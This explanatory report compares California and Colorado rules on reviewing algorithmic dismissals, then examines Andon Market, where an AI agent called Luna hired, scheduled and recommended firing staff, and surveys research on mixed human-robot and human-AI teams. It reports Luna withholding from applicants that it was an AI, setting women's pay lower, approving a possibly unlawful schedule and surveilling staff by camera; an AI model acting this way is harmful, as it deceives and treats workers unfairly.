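A warehouse manager receives a productivity score of 31 out of 100 for one of her pickers and spends ten minutes reviewing his file. The scanner log shows that he handled far fewer items per hour than his colleagues, which matches the score, so she dismisses him on 1 September 2027. Neither the log nor the score shows that a shift leader had moved him to an aisle of furniture and garden equipment, where everyone is slow.

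In California, someone had to corroborate the decision because the employer relied primarily on the score. The manager did this by comparing the score with the log, since the law allows corroboration from the tool's own data. A ten-minute review may well be enough. The picker receives a notice on the day he is dismissed and can ask for a description of his data. If he recognises the mistake, he can complain to the Labor Commissioner, but the employer can reply that it followed the procedure.

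In Colorado, the manager saw the score, so the rules presume that it materially influenced her. The employer would struggle to rebut this with ten minutes of reading and a decision that matched the score. The picker therefore has the right to an explanation and a review, with these deadlines:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Employer explains the decision and the tool's role | 30 days after the decision | 1 October |
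| Picker asks for a human review | – | He asks on 6 October |
| Employer confirms the request | 10 days | 16 October |
| Employer completes the review | 45 days | 20 November |

If he asks for more information about the tool, the employer has 15 days to respond. The rules also prohibit using AI to assist in the review, so the reviewer can't ask a chatbot to summarise the file and recommend an outcome.

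A reviewer who considers primary evidence should look at where he was working and find the furniture. She can then override the dismissal. But the review could end 80 days after he lost his job, and the employer might argue that a review wasn't commercially reasonable.

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| When a person has to check | Before the employer uses the score | After the dismissal, on request |
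| Qualifications of the reviewer | None specified | Training, authority and enough information about the tool |
| Can the scanner log be enough? | Yes | Probably not, if other relevant evidence is available |
| Does a person have to hear from the picker? | No | Not expressly, but he can explain the problem in his request |
| Who can enforce these duties? | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | Attorney General |
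| Likely result | He stays dismissed | He has a good chance of getting the decision changed, but late |

Colorado's procedure is more likely to reveal this mistake, but California's is more likely to prevent one because the review happens before he loses any pay. A law with California's timing and Colorado's definition would have protected him better than either does. An employer can combine the two voluntarily, and if it keeps a record of the first review, it may also satisfy Colorado's rules on rebutting the presumption.

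### Is the tool's own data independent evidence?

Comparing a score with the data behind it can reveal that the software mixed up two employees, left out a week or made an arithmetic mistake. It usually can't reveal that the data was wrong or incomplete. The picker's score matches the log because the software calculated it from the log.

The value of a check depends on how often it would confirm a misleading score. In this invented example, 80 of the 100 employees with low productivity scores are slow. The other 20 only appear slow because the software lacks some relevant information.

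| What the manager checks | Slow employees it confirms as slow | Other employees it wrongly confirms as slow | Share of confirmed employees who really are slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner log | 80 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 81% |
| Opinion of a supervisor who has seen the score | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 84% |
| Opinion of a supervisor who has not seen the score | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 92% |

Before any check, 80% of the employees with low scores are slow. Among those the log confirms, 81% are slow, so checking the log adds almost nothing. An employer that dismissed everyone the log confirmed would wrongly dismiss 19 people. The supervisor who hasn't seen the score would wrongly confirm only six. She would also miss eight employees who are slow, but the employer may accept that in order to dismiss fewer people by mistake.

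The middle row shows that choosing another item from California's list doesn't by itself guarantee independence. A supervisor's evaluation is on the list, but a supervisor who receives the scores every Monday may largely repeat them. A personnel file full of automatic warnings has the same problem.

Some of the data a tool uses can still be very good evidence. If software rates a call-centre worker as rude, a manager can listen to the same recordings the tool used. She may reach a different conclusion because she can hear that the customer was shouting, or that the worker was making a joke the customer enjoyed. A recording contains much more information than the score based on it, which isn't true of a column of scan times.

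The earlier requirement of an independent investigation would have dealt with this better, although the law would have needed to define "independent." Under the current law, a careful employer in California can add two inexpensive steps. It can consult someone who knows the employee's work but hasn't seen the score, and it can ask the employee for an explanation before deciding, which would have given the picker a chance to mention the furniture.

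## Andon Market: an AI manager with human employees

An AI agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. Luna hires, schedules and evaluates the people who work there, whereas the California and Colorado laws assume that a human manager consults a tool. In August 2026 Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, announced what it believed was the first case of an AI boss firing a human employee.

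Software had prepared dismissals before, for example at Amazon. Unlike that software, Luna runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so it can discuss an employee's conduct as well as count warnings. But people at Andon Labs took part in nearly every stage of this dismissal, and the published accounts disagree about some of what happened.

### The shop and its legal owner

Andon Labs studies AI agents by having them run real businesses. It signed a three-year lease in the Cow Hollow neighbourhood, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna runs the shop by email and telephone and watches it through security cameras.

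The shop opened on 1 April, pays $7,500 a month in rent, and has not made a profit. LobsterBlog, drawing on TIME's reporting, gives a balance of $61,186 after five months, down about $39,000. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* says that the shop was down $62,000 after four months, but that figure may be the money left rather than the money lost.

Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay and legal protections, according to Fortune (2026). The shop's website attributes a quote to "Luna, Owner", but Luna told Sherwood News that Andon Labs owns the shop entirely. Being employed by Andon Labs protects the staff if Luna runs out of money, and it makes the company answerable for how Luna treats them.

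### Hiring and pay

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. Some received an offer after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. Luna turned down computer science students who were curious about the experiment, because they had no retail experience.

Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. The Next Web quotes Luna as saying that this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it would confuse people and put off good candidates. Luna may be wrong about that, since most applicants who had a choice in the recruitment trial in the Philippines picked the AI interviewer over a human. But someone might accept a half-hour interview with an AI and not want one as a boss, which is a good reason to tell applicants before they take the job.

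Luna also set the women's pay $2 an hour lower than the man's, according to SUCCESS. An equal-pay claim can rest on a comparison between two people, even though about three employees are too few for a statistical test to show a pattern. The man may have had more experience, but Andon Labs would have to justify the difference, so it needs to know why Luna set those rates.

### Schedules and cameras

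The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. Later it approved a schedule with work seven days a week, which may have broken California labour law. Luna and Mona, an AI agent that runs a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs, approved all 26 time-off requests they received, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises The Decoder's report on the experiment. The Hustle reports that Luna granted days off even when this meant closing the shop.

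Luna was much stricter when camera footage showed an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, and it tightened the rules in the staff handbook. Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* reports that even one of Andon Labs' founders found this dystopian.

A few minutes of phone use did less harm than repeatedly opening the shop late, but the phone was visible in a single piece of footage, while repeated lateness shows up only if someone adds up the shifts. TechFeed reports a similar diagnosis from Andon Labs: current agents follow direct instructions well but are bad at tracking information over long periods and at acting without a prompt.

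Luna also left its staff unable to work without it. Two visitors from a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy mugs in June while Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised it. Completing the purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

### How the dismissal happened

Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, covered the dismissal for TIME, and Katherine Li interviewed Andon Labs for Business Insider. Andon Labs also published its own account on 14 August. Together with the outlets that summarised them, these give the following sequence:

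1. Six days before hiring the employee, Luna wrote a staff handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further lateness to dismissal.
2. The employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of them, working alone, the employee opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. By this time it had lost track of the handbook.
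3. There were other problems. Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then changed its mind, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. Another time, the employee announced a trip to the store that would have left the shop unattended, and Luna replied "STOP".
4. Staff at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the handbook and reconsider the employee. Luna found the rules and proposed a warning.
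5. A staff member pointed out that the employee had already had several formal discussions, including a written warning. Luna then reviewed the full history and recommended dismissal for lateness, breaking the spending rules, ignoring instructions and unreliability. It also offered an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.
6. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee.

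Under the handbook, the employee should have been warned far sooner. The employee was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival came on the ninth shift at the latest. If those nine shifts fell within 30 days, a formal warning was due by then. Ordinary attendance software with a fixed rule would have flagged the third late arrival the same day.

### Where the accounts conflict

The accounts disagree most about whether Luna warned the employee before recommending dismissal. The Next Web and *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) both say that it did so repeatedly. According to TechFeed, an earlier article by Andon Labs said that Luna and Mona had responded to 27 unexcused late arrivals without issuing any warnings. Both could be true if Luna issued the warnings after the period the article covered, or if a person at Andon Labs issued them.

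This affects how fair the dismissal was. An employee who has had a written warning knows that the job is at risk. The Hustle says Luna answered "no worries" when staff were late, so they could reasonably have concluded that the lateness was acceptable.

TechFeed reports that Luna first proposed only a verbal warning, but Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* says it proposed a formal warning. Accounts also differ on who told the employee about the dismissal. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that Luna terminated the employee and delivered the news. But Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna thought the news should come in a conversation, and that a person therefore delivered it. The news agency Bernama (2026) also reports that Andon Labs' staff carried out the dismissal.

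The wording of the first prompt matters more than either of these details. According to The Next Web, Andon Labs asked whether the employee was still a good fit. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs told Luna to look for the handbook and the grounds for dismissal, which comes close to asking Luna to dismiss the employee.

### Who decided

OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, states that the AI fired the employee. This gives Luna too much of the responsibility. Luna recommended the dismissal, but Andon Labs had the authority to reject that recommendation and made the decision. Andon Labs also chose when to raise the matter and supplied the history that changed Luna's recommendation.

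Luna still influenced the outcome, because it weighed the evidence and wrote the reasons, and Andon Labs might have accepted the improvement plan if Luna had preferred it. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said that the company would step in over an illegal or unethical decision and did not consider this one to be either. By that standard, the reviewers were checking whether the dismissal was acceptable, which is an easier test to pass than whether it was the best option.

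The people who reviewed Luna's recommendation were also not independent, because they worked at the company that had prompted Luna to reconsider the employee. Such a review might satisfy California's SB 947 once it applies, but a recommendation that changes after a prompt is weak evidence that the prompter was right. A reviewer who hadn't taken part in the conversation and who asked the employee about the late arrivals would have been a better check.

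Petersson's rule has another weakness, because it applies only to decisions that Luna makes, and for months the problem was that Luna made no decision. A person who only reviews an AI manager's proposals would never have seen the 11 late arrivals that Luna failed to record. To find them, someone has to compare the clock-in times with the personnel file.

### The same case with seven models

Andon Labs replayed the case three times with each of seven AI models, and did the same for the choice of a replacement. The replacement had changed jobs often and, according to Barmann, had missed the first interview.

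| What the models had to decide | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether to dismiss the late employee | Four models recommended dismissal all three times, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did |
| Whether to hire the replacement | All 21 runs recommended hiring |
| The same question, after a reminder of the previous employee's conduct | 18 of 21 runs wanted to check references first |
| The same question, after no referee had responded and the applicant had worked a paid trial shift | 17 of 21 runs recommended hiring |

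TechFeed reports that the more capable models recommended dismissal more consistently. After an X user predicted that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would not fire the employee, Andon Labs tested it and found that it recommended dismissal in 20% of runs. Critics had accused GPT-4o of agreeing with users too readily. That tendency could explain its leniency towards staff, but the connection is unproven.

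With only three runs per model, a model that recommends dismissal 80% of the time has about an even chance of recommending it every time, and one that recommends it 20% of the time, like GPT-4o, has about an even chance of never recommending it. GPT-5.6 Terra may therefore be no more lenient than GPT-4o, and the four unanimous models may differ less from the others than they appear to.

Terra is also an exception to the pattern. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Willison (2026), describes it as a balanced model for everyday work, below the company's flagship. But Terra is much newer and more capable than GPT-4o, so if capability alone explained the results, it should have recommended dismissal more often.

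Recommending dismissal more often does not show better judgement either. The handbook allowed dismissal, but Luna had neglected the handbook for months, and a final warning with two weeks to improve was defensible. The stronger models may have given more weight to the written rules, or to the direction of the staff's questions if the replays included them. Andon Labs could distinguish between these explanations by replaying the case with neutral questions, and again with an employee who had a good excuse.

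Petersson told Business Insider that Luna's behavior in the experiment did not show AI managers to be more ruthless, since "a human boss would probably fire them much sooner". But he also warns about future models. Barmann quotes him as saying that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless and follow goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. The replays give this prediction a little support.

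### What a better model could fix

Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to The Next Web. TechFeed names Opus 4.8 instead, and OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) mentions models from both Anthropic and Google. Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range line, so stronger models were available. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that by 2 December a screen in the shop read "Claude Fable 5.2". The earlier failures are therefore a poor guide to how well the shop's current model manages people.

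A stronger model would probably lose fewer rotas and make better use of a handbook it wrote months ago. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) had already found weak long-term planning in the agents that ran its vending machines, and models have improved a great deal since then. Some of these problems could be fixed without a better model. For example, a calendar that sent Luna the attendance record every Friday would have made the lateness hard to miss.

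The hiring results are less encouraging, because all seven models recommended the replacement every time. Switching among them would not have helped. Andon Labs finally required at least one reference. Luna could not obtain one, so the applicant did not get the job. The company's earlier work with Anthropic on Project Vend, an AI-run office shop, had a similar result. A newer model with better tools raised revenue, but Anthropic still found it naive about contracts and impostors.

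Other problems would remain however capable the model was. If Luna goes offline, employees need permission to take payments without it. If it schedules someone for seven days in a row, Andon Labs owes any overtime premium. If a dismissed employee sues, the company is the defendant and will have to explain a decision based partly on a conversation between its staff and a language model. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in the University of Miami's business law review, argues that when AI decides without human oversight, both the business that uses it and the vendor that designed it may be liable. Andon Labs both designed Luna and uses it, although Anthropic supplies the underlying model. This makes it harder for Andon Labs than for Workday and its customers to argue that somebody else made the decision.

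Luna also received an unusual amount of attention. *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company by its investor Y Combinator, lists a team of ten, and Luna had hired three people before the dismissal. Even with other experiments to run, the researchers could read one shop's conversations closely, which would not be possible in a chain that assigned one human supervisor to fifty such shops.

The same profile calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage", yet human employment and human review protect the staff at Andon Market. The company may mean that such protection can't continue on a large scale. The experiments with recruiters give some reason to agree, but they don't show that an AI manager would be safe without review.

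### How employees react to an AI manager

The staff at Andon Market have mixed opinions. One told Pirate Wires after the dismissal that the job was the easiest he'd ever had and that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal didn't worry him, because he had found the colleague unreliable. He worried more that Luna was failing to make money. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), a Ukrainian report on TIME's article, quotes an employee who found the experience nauseating and stayed because he needed work.

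These reactions come from a few people with guaranteed pay and a lenient manager that journalists keep visiting. Someone who depends on an AI manager for next week's shifts may feel differently and be less willing to say so.

Larger studies, such as Margalit and Raviv's experiment on praise from an algorithm, have looked at how people respond when a machine evaluates them. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri put participants in teams of three under a human or AI manager presented as male, female or of unspecified gender. The manager chose the best performer for an extra award and refused the others, and the study tested how participants reacted to the manager.

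Before the award, participants had no strong preference for any type of manager. Afterwards, winners considered their manager fairer, more competent and more trustworthy, while the other participants were more critical. Winners were especially positive about male managers, human or AI. Those who didn't win judged female managers more harshly, particularly female AI managers.

An employer therefore can't assume that staff will see an AI manager as neutral. Luna has a woman's name, and the people who run the shop call it "she". If the result applies at the shop, staff may resent a refusal from Luna more than the same refusal from an AI manager with a man's name. A gender-neutral name might reduce resentment toward the AI, but it wouldn't help the women who manage people elsewhere in the company.

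It is uncertain how far these experimental results carry over to real workplaces. Participants in such experiments lose a small bonus and leave, while an employee who loses a promotion has to work for the same manager the next day. The higher stakes could make resentment stronger. But the effect of perceived gender could also fade over months of working with a manager, as employees get better evidence than a name to judge by. Laboratory tasks are better evidence about first reactions than about who will quit, complain or stop trying after a year.

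They also leave out what employees can do together. A study described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) examined how Wikipedia's volunteer editors reacted to ClueBot, a program that judged their edits and sometimes overruled them. ClueBot caught about 70% of the problematic edits identified as vandalism. Editors objected to some of its decisions during weeks of public debate over whether to approve the program. Its developers responded by refining its rules, limiting its authority and creating formal ways to challenge it.

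Unlike most employees, Wikipedia's editors could argue in public before the program had final approval, and they didn't depend on Wikipedia for their income. Three people in a shop have much less bargaining power, especially if their only manager is the software they want to complain about. An employer that wants to hear such complaints needs to give staff a person to contact who can overrule the AI manager.

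## Mixed teams: who assigns the work among people, robots and AI agents

At Andon Market, Luna gave the instructions and people carried them out. In a mixed team, where people work alongside robots or AI agents, it is less obvious who should assign the tasks. A manager could do it, the workers could choose for themselves, or the software that controls the machines could decide for everyone.

Assigning a task can lead to a personnel decision, though it isn't one itself. The warehouse picker in the earlier example got a low productivity score because a shift leader had moved him to a furniture aisle. If scheduling software had moved him there, one program would have caused the low score and another would have used it against him.

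### Teams with a robot at MIT

Some of the earliest experiments on this question took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) had 24 people assemble a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant, who was one of the experimenters. The model came in eight kits. Someone had to fetch each kit, check its parts and build it. The robot could only fetch, and it was slower at this than most people.

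Each participant did the job three times, with a different person or machine assigning the tasks each time. The robot's software always decided the order of the work.

| Who assigned the tasks | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds | 897 seconds |
| The participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds | 672 seconds |
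| The robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds | 550 seconds |

The team was fastest when the robot assigned all the work, but about four-fifths of the time saved was planning time. Participants planned with pen and paper and did each kind of planning only once, so they would probably have become quicker with practice. The assembly itself was 11% faster under the robot's plan than under the participant's.

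Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, although the researchers had expected people to prefer sharing the decision. One participant said that comparing times for three workers had been a headache. A minority disagreed, including one who wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers".

When participants chose their own tasks, they took on about 12% more work than the robot would have given them. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how long their own work will take. If a manager lets staff choose their tasks, the keenest may therefore overload themselves and hold up the team.

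In a second experiment, a person took the robot's place and pretended to plan on paper, while the same software secretly produced the schedule. Participants liked and trusted this person more than others had liked the robot, but who assigned the tasks made little difference to their satisfaction. The preference for handing over control was much clearer with a robot than with a human colleague, perhaps partly because a robot that could plan was impressive in 2015.

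The participants were students and young professionals who worked with the robot for a single 90-minute session. The robot didn't affect their pay, and nobody expected it to take their job. Factory workers who follow a robot's schedule long term may care more about having a say in it.

### A schedule for two people and a robot

Suppose Ana, Ben and a robot have to fetch and build two kits, which makes four tasks. Nobody can build a kit before it arrives. The kits are on separate shelves, so two workers can fetch at the same time.

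| | Ana | Ben | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a kit | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Build a kit | 6 minutes | 8 minutes | Can't build |

It is not best for a manager to give each task to whoever does it fastest, or to have the robot do all the fetching so that the people can build.

| Plan | Most work that anyone has | Team finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| Ana does everything | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |
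| The robot fetches both kits, Ana builds the first and Ben the second | 8 minutes | 16 minutes |
| The robot fetches both kits, Ben builds the first and Ana the second | 8 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Ana fetches a kit for Ben while the robot fetches one for Ana, then each person builds | 9 minutes | 11 minutes |

In the last plan, the team's best builder starts by fetching a kit for someone else. No plan is faster, because Ben needs eight minutes to build a kit and can't have one before the third minute. If Ana built both kits instead, she would need at least 15 minutes.

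The middle two plans assign each task to the same person or robot and differ only in the order of the tasks, yet one takes two minutes longer. They also divide the work most evenly, but Ana and Ben spend too long waiting for the robot. A scheduler therefore has to consider both who does each task and when. The MIT robot's software, Tercio, first looked for an even division of the work and then for a workable order. It repeated this with other divisions, 25 times in all, and kept the best schedule.

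Even this small team can assign its four tasks in 36 ways. With the eight kits in the experiment, there are about 1.7 million ways, not counting differences in order. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method reliably finds the best schedule quickly as the number of tasks grows. Software that finds a good schedule in seconds is useful here, and a manager has little reason to do the scheduling by hand.

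She can still improve the schedule by correcting the times it uses. If Ben has hurt his wrist and now needs 14 minutes to build a kit, the best plan above takes 17 minutes, and it would be faster for Ana to build both kits. The software won't account for this unless someone updates Ben's time. His injury is the same kind of private information that can justify overriding a hiring score, but here the manager can enter it before the software makes the plan.

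### What workers lose when the robot plans

A worker who follows a schedule needs to know what everyone else is doing only when something goes wrong, and by then may have lost track. *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017) tested this loss of awareness with 20 students and a similar Lego task. Each student had three minutes to study the schedule. About 200 seconds into the work, an experimenter stopped the team and asked the student what each member was doing and had done.

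| Average number of mistakes | Participant assigned the tasks | Shared | Robot assigned the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| About what the team was doing at that moment | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| About everything the team had done so far | 3.4 | 6.7 | 7.9 |

The exact figures are uncertain because each group had six to eight people, but participants clearly knew less about the team when the robot had made the plan. Sharing the decision seems to have kept people aware of what was happening at the time, but not of what had happened earlier.

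The same paper describes two experiments on people's task preferences. Most participants preferred building to fetching, and liked a robot better when it took this into account. But they also liked being busy. In one experiment, the robot happened to give people more work when it went against their preferences (448 seconds, compared with 373 when it followed them), and people who had more work tended to rate the team more highly. A further experiment varied workload and task preference separately and found that both mattered. So a worker who gets only his favourite tasks may still be unhappy if he spends half the shift waiting for them.

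Participants who were busy with tasks they liked also felt more strongly that the team had worked as fast as possible, although all the schedules took about the same time. Workers' impressions are therefore weak evidence that a schedule is efficient. The preference for being busy may disappear over an eight-hour shift, especially in physically tiring work.

### Working with software agents

An AI agent in an office has no body, which may affect how people use its advice. In his doctoral research, Gombolay (2017) found that experts relied on a scheduling algorithm more appropriately when it came with a physical robot than when it was only a computer program. The MIT robot could also only fetch items, whereas office agents do the same kind of work as their human teammates.

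In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) recruited 2,234 people online to create ads for a think tank's annual report. They randomly paired each participant with another person or with an AI agent running on GPT-4o. The partners shared a screen and a chat window for 40 minutes. The agent could write text, choose or generate images and send messages, but couldn't submit an ad.

People with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads per person. Independent raters thought their text was better and their images slightly worse. Their texts also resembled one another more. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well.

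The 50% figure compares ads per person, and a human pair has two people. The published totals imply about 7.7 ads for each human pair and 5.8 for each person with an agent. An employer that replaced one member of every pair with this agent would get fewer ads but pay much less in wages. If it split up the pairs and gave everyone an agent, it would get more ads.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the AI, because nobody in it worked alone. Both members of a human pair had to confirm each ad, and the time they spent agreeing may explain part of the difference. GPT-4o is more than two years old, so its weakness with images is poor evidence about current agents.

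In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to work on real product problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. In the published version, which covers 791 professionals, individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. The researchers ran the trial in summer 2024, according to One Useful Thing's piece of the same name, so the AI they tested is now old. Four of the paper's authors work at Procter & Gamble.

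Given this result, it may be sensible for a manager to halve her teams for a single, well-defined assignment. But with a second person on the team, somebody still knows the project when the first is ill or resigns, and an experiment with short assignments can't measure that benefit.

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company used in their ordinary work over five months. The agent had its own account and read each team's chats and documents. It could also act without being asked, for example by filing a software bug that someone had mentioned in conversation, scheduling a meeting or suggesting that two people continue an argument elsewhere.

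The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams. The agent often missed unwritten rules about how a team worked, which disrupted people. Users also disagreed about what kind of colleague it was supposed to be. They thought it should earn its independence step by step instead of having all its powers from the first day. Interviews with 17 people can't show how common these problems are, but they show that an agent can have the same access as a human colleague without knowing what that colleague would know.

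### When combining people and AI helps

A mixed team can do better than people working alone but worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared all three using 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

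| Comparison | Average difference for the combination |
|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 |
| With the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involve a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results. The last two rows are much clearer. Adding a person helped when the person was better at the task than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

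Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and others in which people classified hotel reviews as real or fake and identified birds in photographs. The last row below is a calculation of what a person could have achieved if they had always known whose answer was right, assuming the person's errors and the AI's were independent.

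| Correct answers | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Person who always knows whom to trust | 88% | 95% |

People achieved most of the possible gain with the birds. But when they judged the reviews, they were little better than chance and still overruled an AI that was usually right.

These experiments predate current AI, which is better than people at many more tasks than earlier systems were. The losses in the table's last row may therefore now occur in more kinds of work, including some where people used to improve the result.

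In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, as in the recruitment experiments described earlier. Most of the experiments therefore did not test a team in the MIT sense. Only three assigned separate parts of the work to people and the AI in advance. Their average result was slightly positive but far too uncertain to show that dividing the work is better.

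The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the same studies and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition where participants learned whether their answers were right. When people saw the AI's explanations but never the right answers, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.31. When people saw both, the combination tended to do better, by about 0.30, though this result is less certain.

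No study varied the feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. A role for feedback would still fit the experiment in which participants relied too much on a hiring tool once they could read its reasoning. People have trouble evaluating an explanation if they never learn when similar ones were wrong.

A team can combine independent judgements instead of letting one person overrule the AI, as in the earlier example of a hiring test and a manager's estimate. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI models together were more accurate than either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. A manager could similarly combine several people's estimates of how long a project will take with an agent's, provided that nobody sees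 the agent's estimate before making their own.

### Assigning, stopping and handing over

The MIT researchers' advice about who should assign the work depends on how often people will have to step in. If they will rarely need to, or if a slow response would do little harm, the robot can make the schedule. If people often have to rearrange the work, or a mistake would be expensive, a person should keep the main authority, because someone who made the plan knows more about its current state. Some participants in the 2015 experiment suggested a compromise in which the robot assigns the tasks but a worker who is overwhelmed or bored can change them. That would also give workers a way to report facts like Ben's wrist.

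Anyone standing near a robot should be able to stop it at once without asking a manager. Restarting it is different, because whoever does it has to know where everyone is and which tasks are half finished. The employer should also leave the stoppage out of the worker's productivity figures, or people will hesitate to stop the robot.

Software agents need an equivalent. In the study by Qadri and colleagues, an administrator in each team chose which folders and documents the agent could open by default. Team members could tag any message or document to keep the agent from reading it, and removing the agent from a chat cut off its access there. These controls limit what the agent can read, but an agent that sends emails to customers or changes next week's shifts also needs a control that stops work in progress, and someone on every shift who is allowed to use it.

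After a stop, a person usually has to take over. Suppose the robot in the best plan for Ana and Ben breaks down before it picks up Ana's kit. If Ana hears about it immediately, she can fetch the kit herself after delivering Ben's, and the team finishes after 12 minutes instead of 11. If nobody notices until the eighth minute, the team finishes after 17. The repair is the same in both cases, so the extra five minutes are due entirely to the delay in noticing the breakdown.

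An agent should therefore leave a short record, usable without its help, of what it has finished, started and promised, and what it planned to do next. The employee at Andon Market who couldn't sell a mug while Luna was offline had no such record and no authority to act on one. Teams can find such gaps by switching the agent off for an hour on a quiet day.

### Credit, blame and performance reviews

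It is hard to tell from the finished work who did what. Ju and Aral recorded every message and edit, and estimate that the AI agent wrote 58% of the text in its teams, compared with an average of 50% for a human partner. But they counted characters, so someone who thinks of a good idea for an ad and asks the agent to write it gets almost no credit, while someone who rewrites a decent sentence several times gets a lot.

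People can also wrongly attribute a colleague's work to software. Participants didn't know what kind of partner they had. Of those who worked with a person and later answered a question about what their partner was, 43% thought it was an AI or weren't sure. Where everyone knows that agents are in use, a manager may discount a good report because she assumes an agent wrote it.

Blame should depend on what each person could control. Suppose an AI agent quotes a customer the wrong price. If a salesman read the message and approved it, he is at least partly responsible. If the agent sends messages unless he objects, and it sent 60 while he was in a meeting, whoever chose that setting is mainly responsible. The team should agree on this before something goes wrong, because afterwards everyone has a reason to say somebody else was supervising the agent.

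Mixed teams affect personnel decisions most directly through performance reviews. Suppose one copywriter produces six ads a day with an agent and another produces four without one. This 50% gap matches the average gain from using an agent in the experiment, so it is not evidence that the first copywriter is better. If the manager also decides who gets an agent, she may end up rewarding employees for her own earlier choice. If she gave agents mostly to younger staff, the resulting pay gap could lead to a discrimination claim.

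A fairer comparison covers people who use the same agent on similar assignments, over a period in which the agent did not change. Even then, differences between employees may be harder to see, because agents make people's work more alike. The manager can learn more by reviewing a few pieces of work in detail and asking what the agent proposed, what the employee changed and why. The main question is whether the changes improved the work, as with overrides of a hiring test.

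She should also find out whether the employee can notice when the agent is wrong. Planted test cases, which employers can also use with recruiters, would work here. One example is a draft contract with last year's prices. The employee should know that such tests happen and should see the results, since feedback seems to help people use AI well.

### How many agents one manager can supervise

Supervising agents takes time that a manager also needs for managing people. The agent studied by Qadri and colleagues produced more than 11,000 responses in five months, or roughly 25 per team each week. At two minutes each, a manager could check all of them in about 50 minutes a week. But that agent mostly wrote chat messages. An agent that handles orders or shift changes could take 500 actions a week, and checking them all at the same rate would take nearly 17 hours.

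Suppose a manager has 20 hours a week for supervision and spends one hour with each of her eight direct reports. Then her employer removes a layer of management, and she has 16 direct reports.

| | 8 people | 16 people |
|---|---|---|
| Hours left for agents | 12 | 4 |
| Agents she can check fully, at 25 actions a week each | 14 | 4 |
| Agents she can check fully, at 500 actions a week each | 0 | 0 |
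| Agents she can supervise by checking 50 of 500 actions | 7 | 2 |

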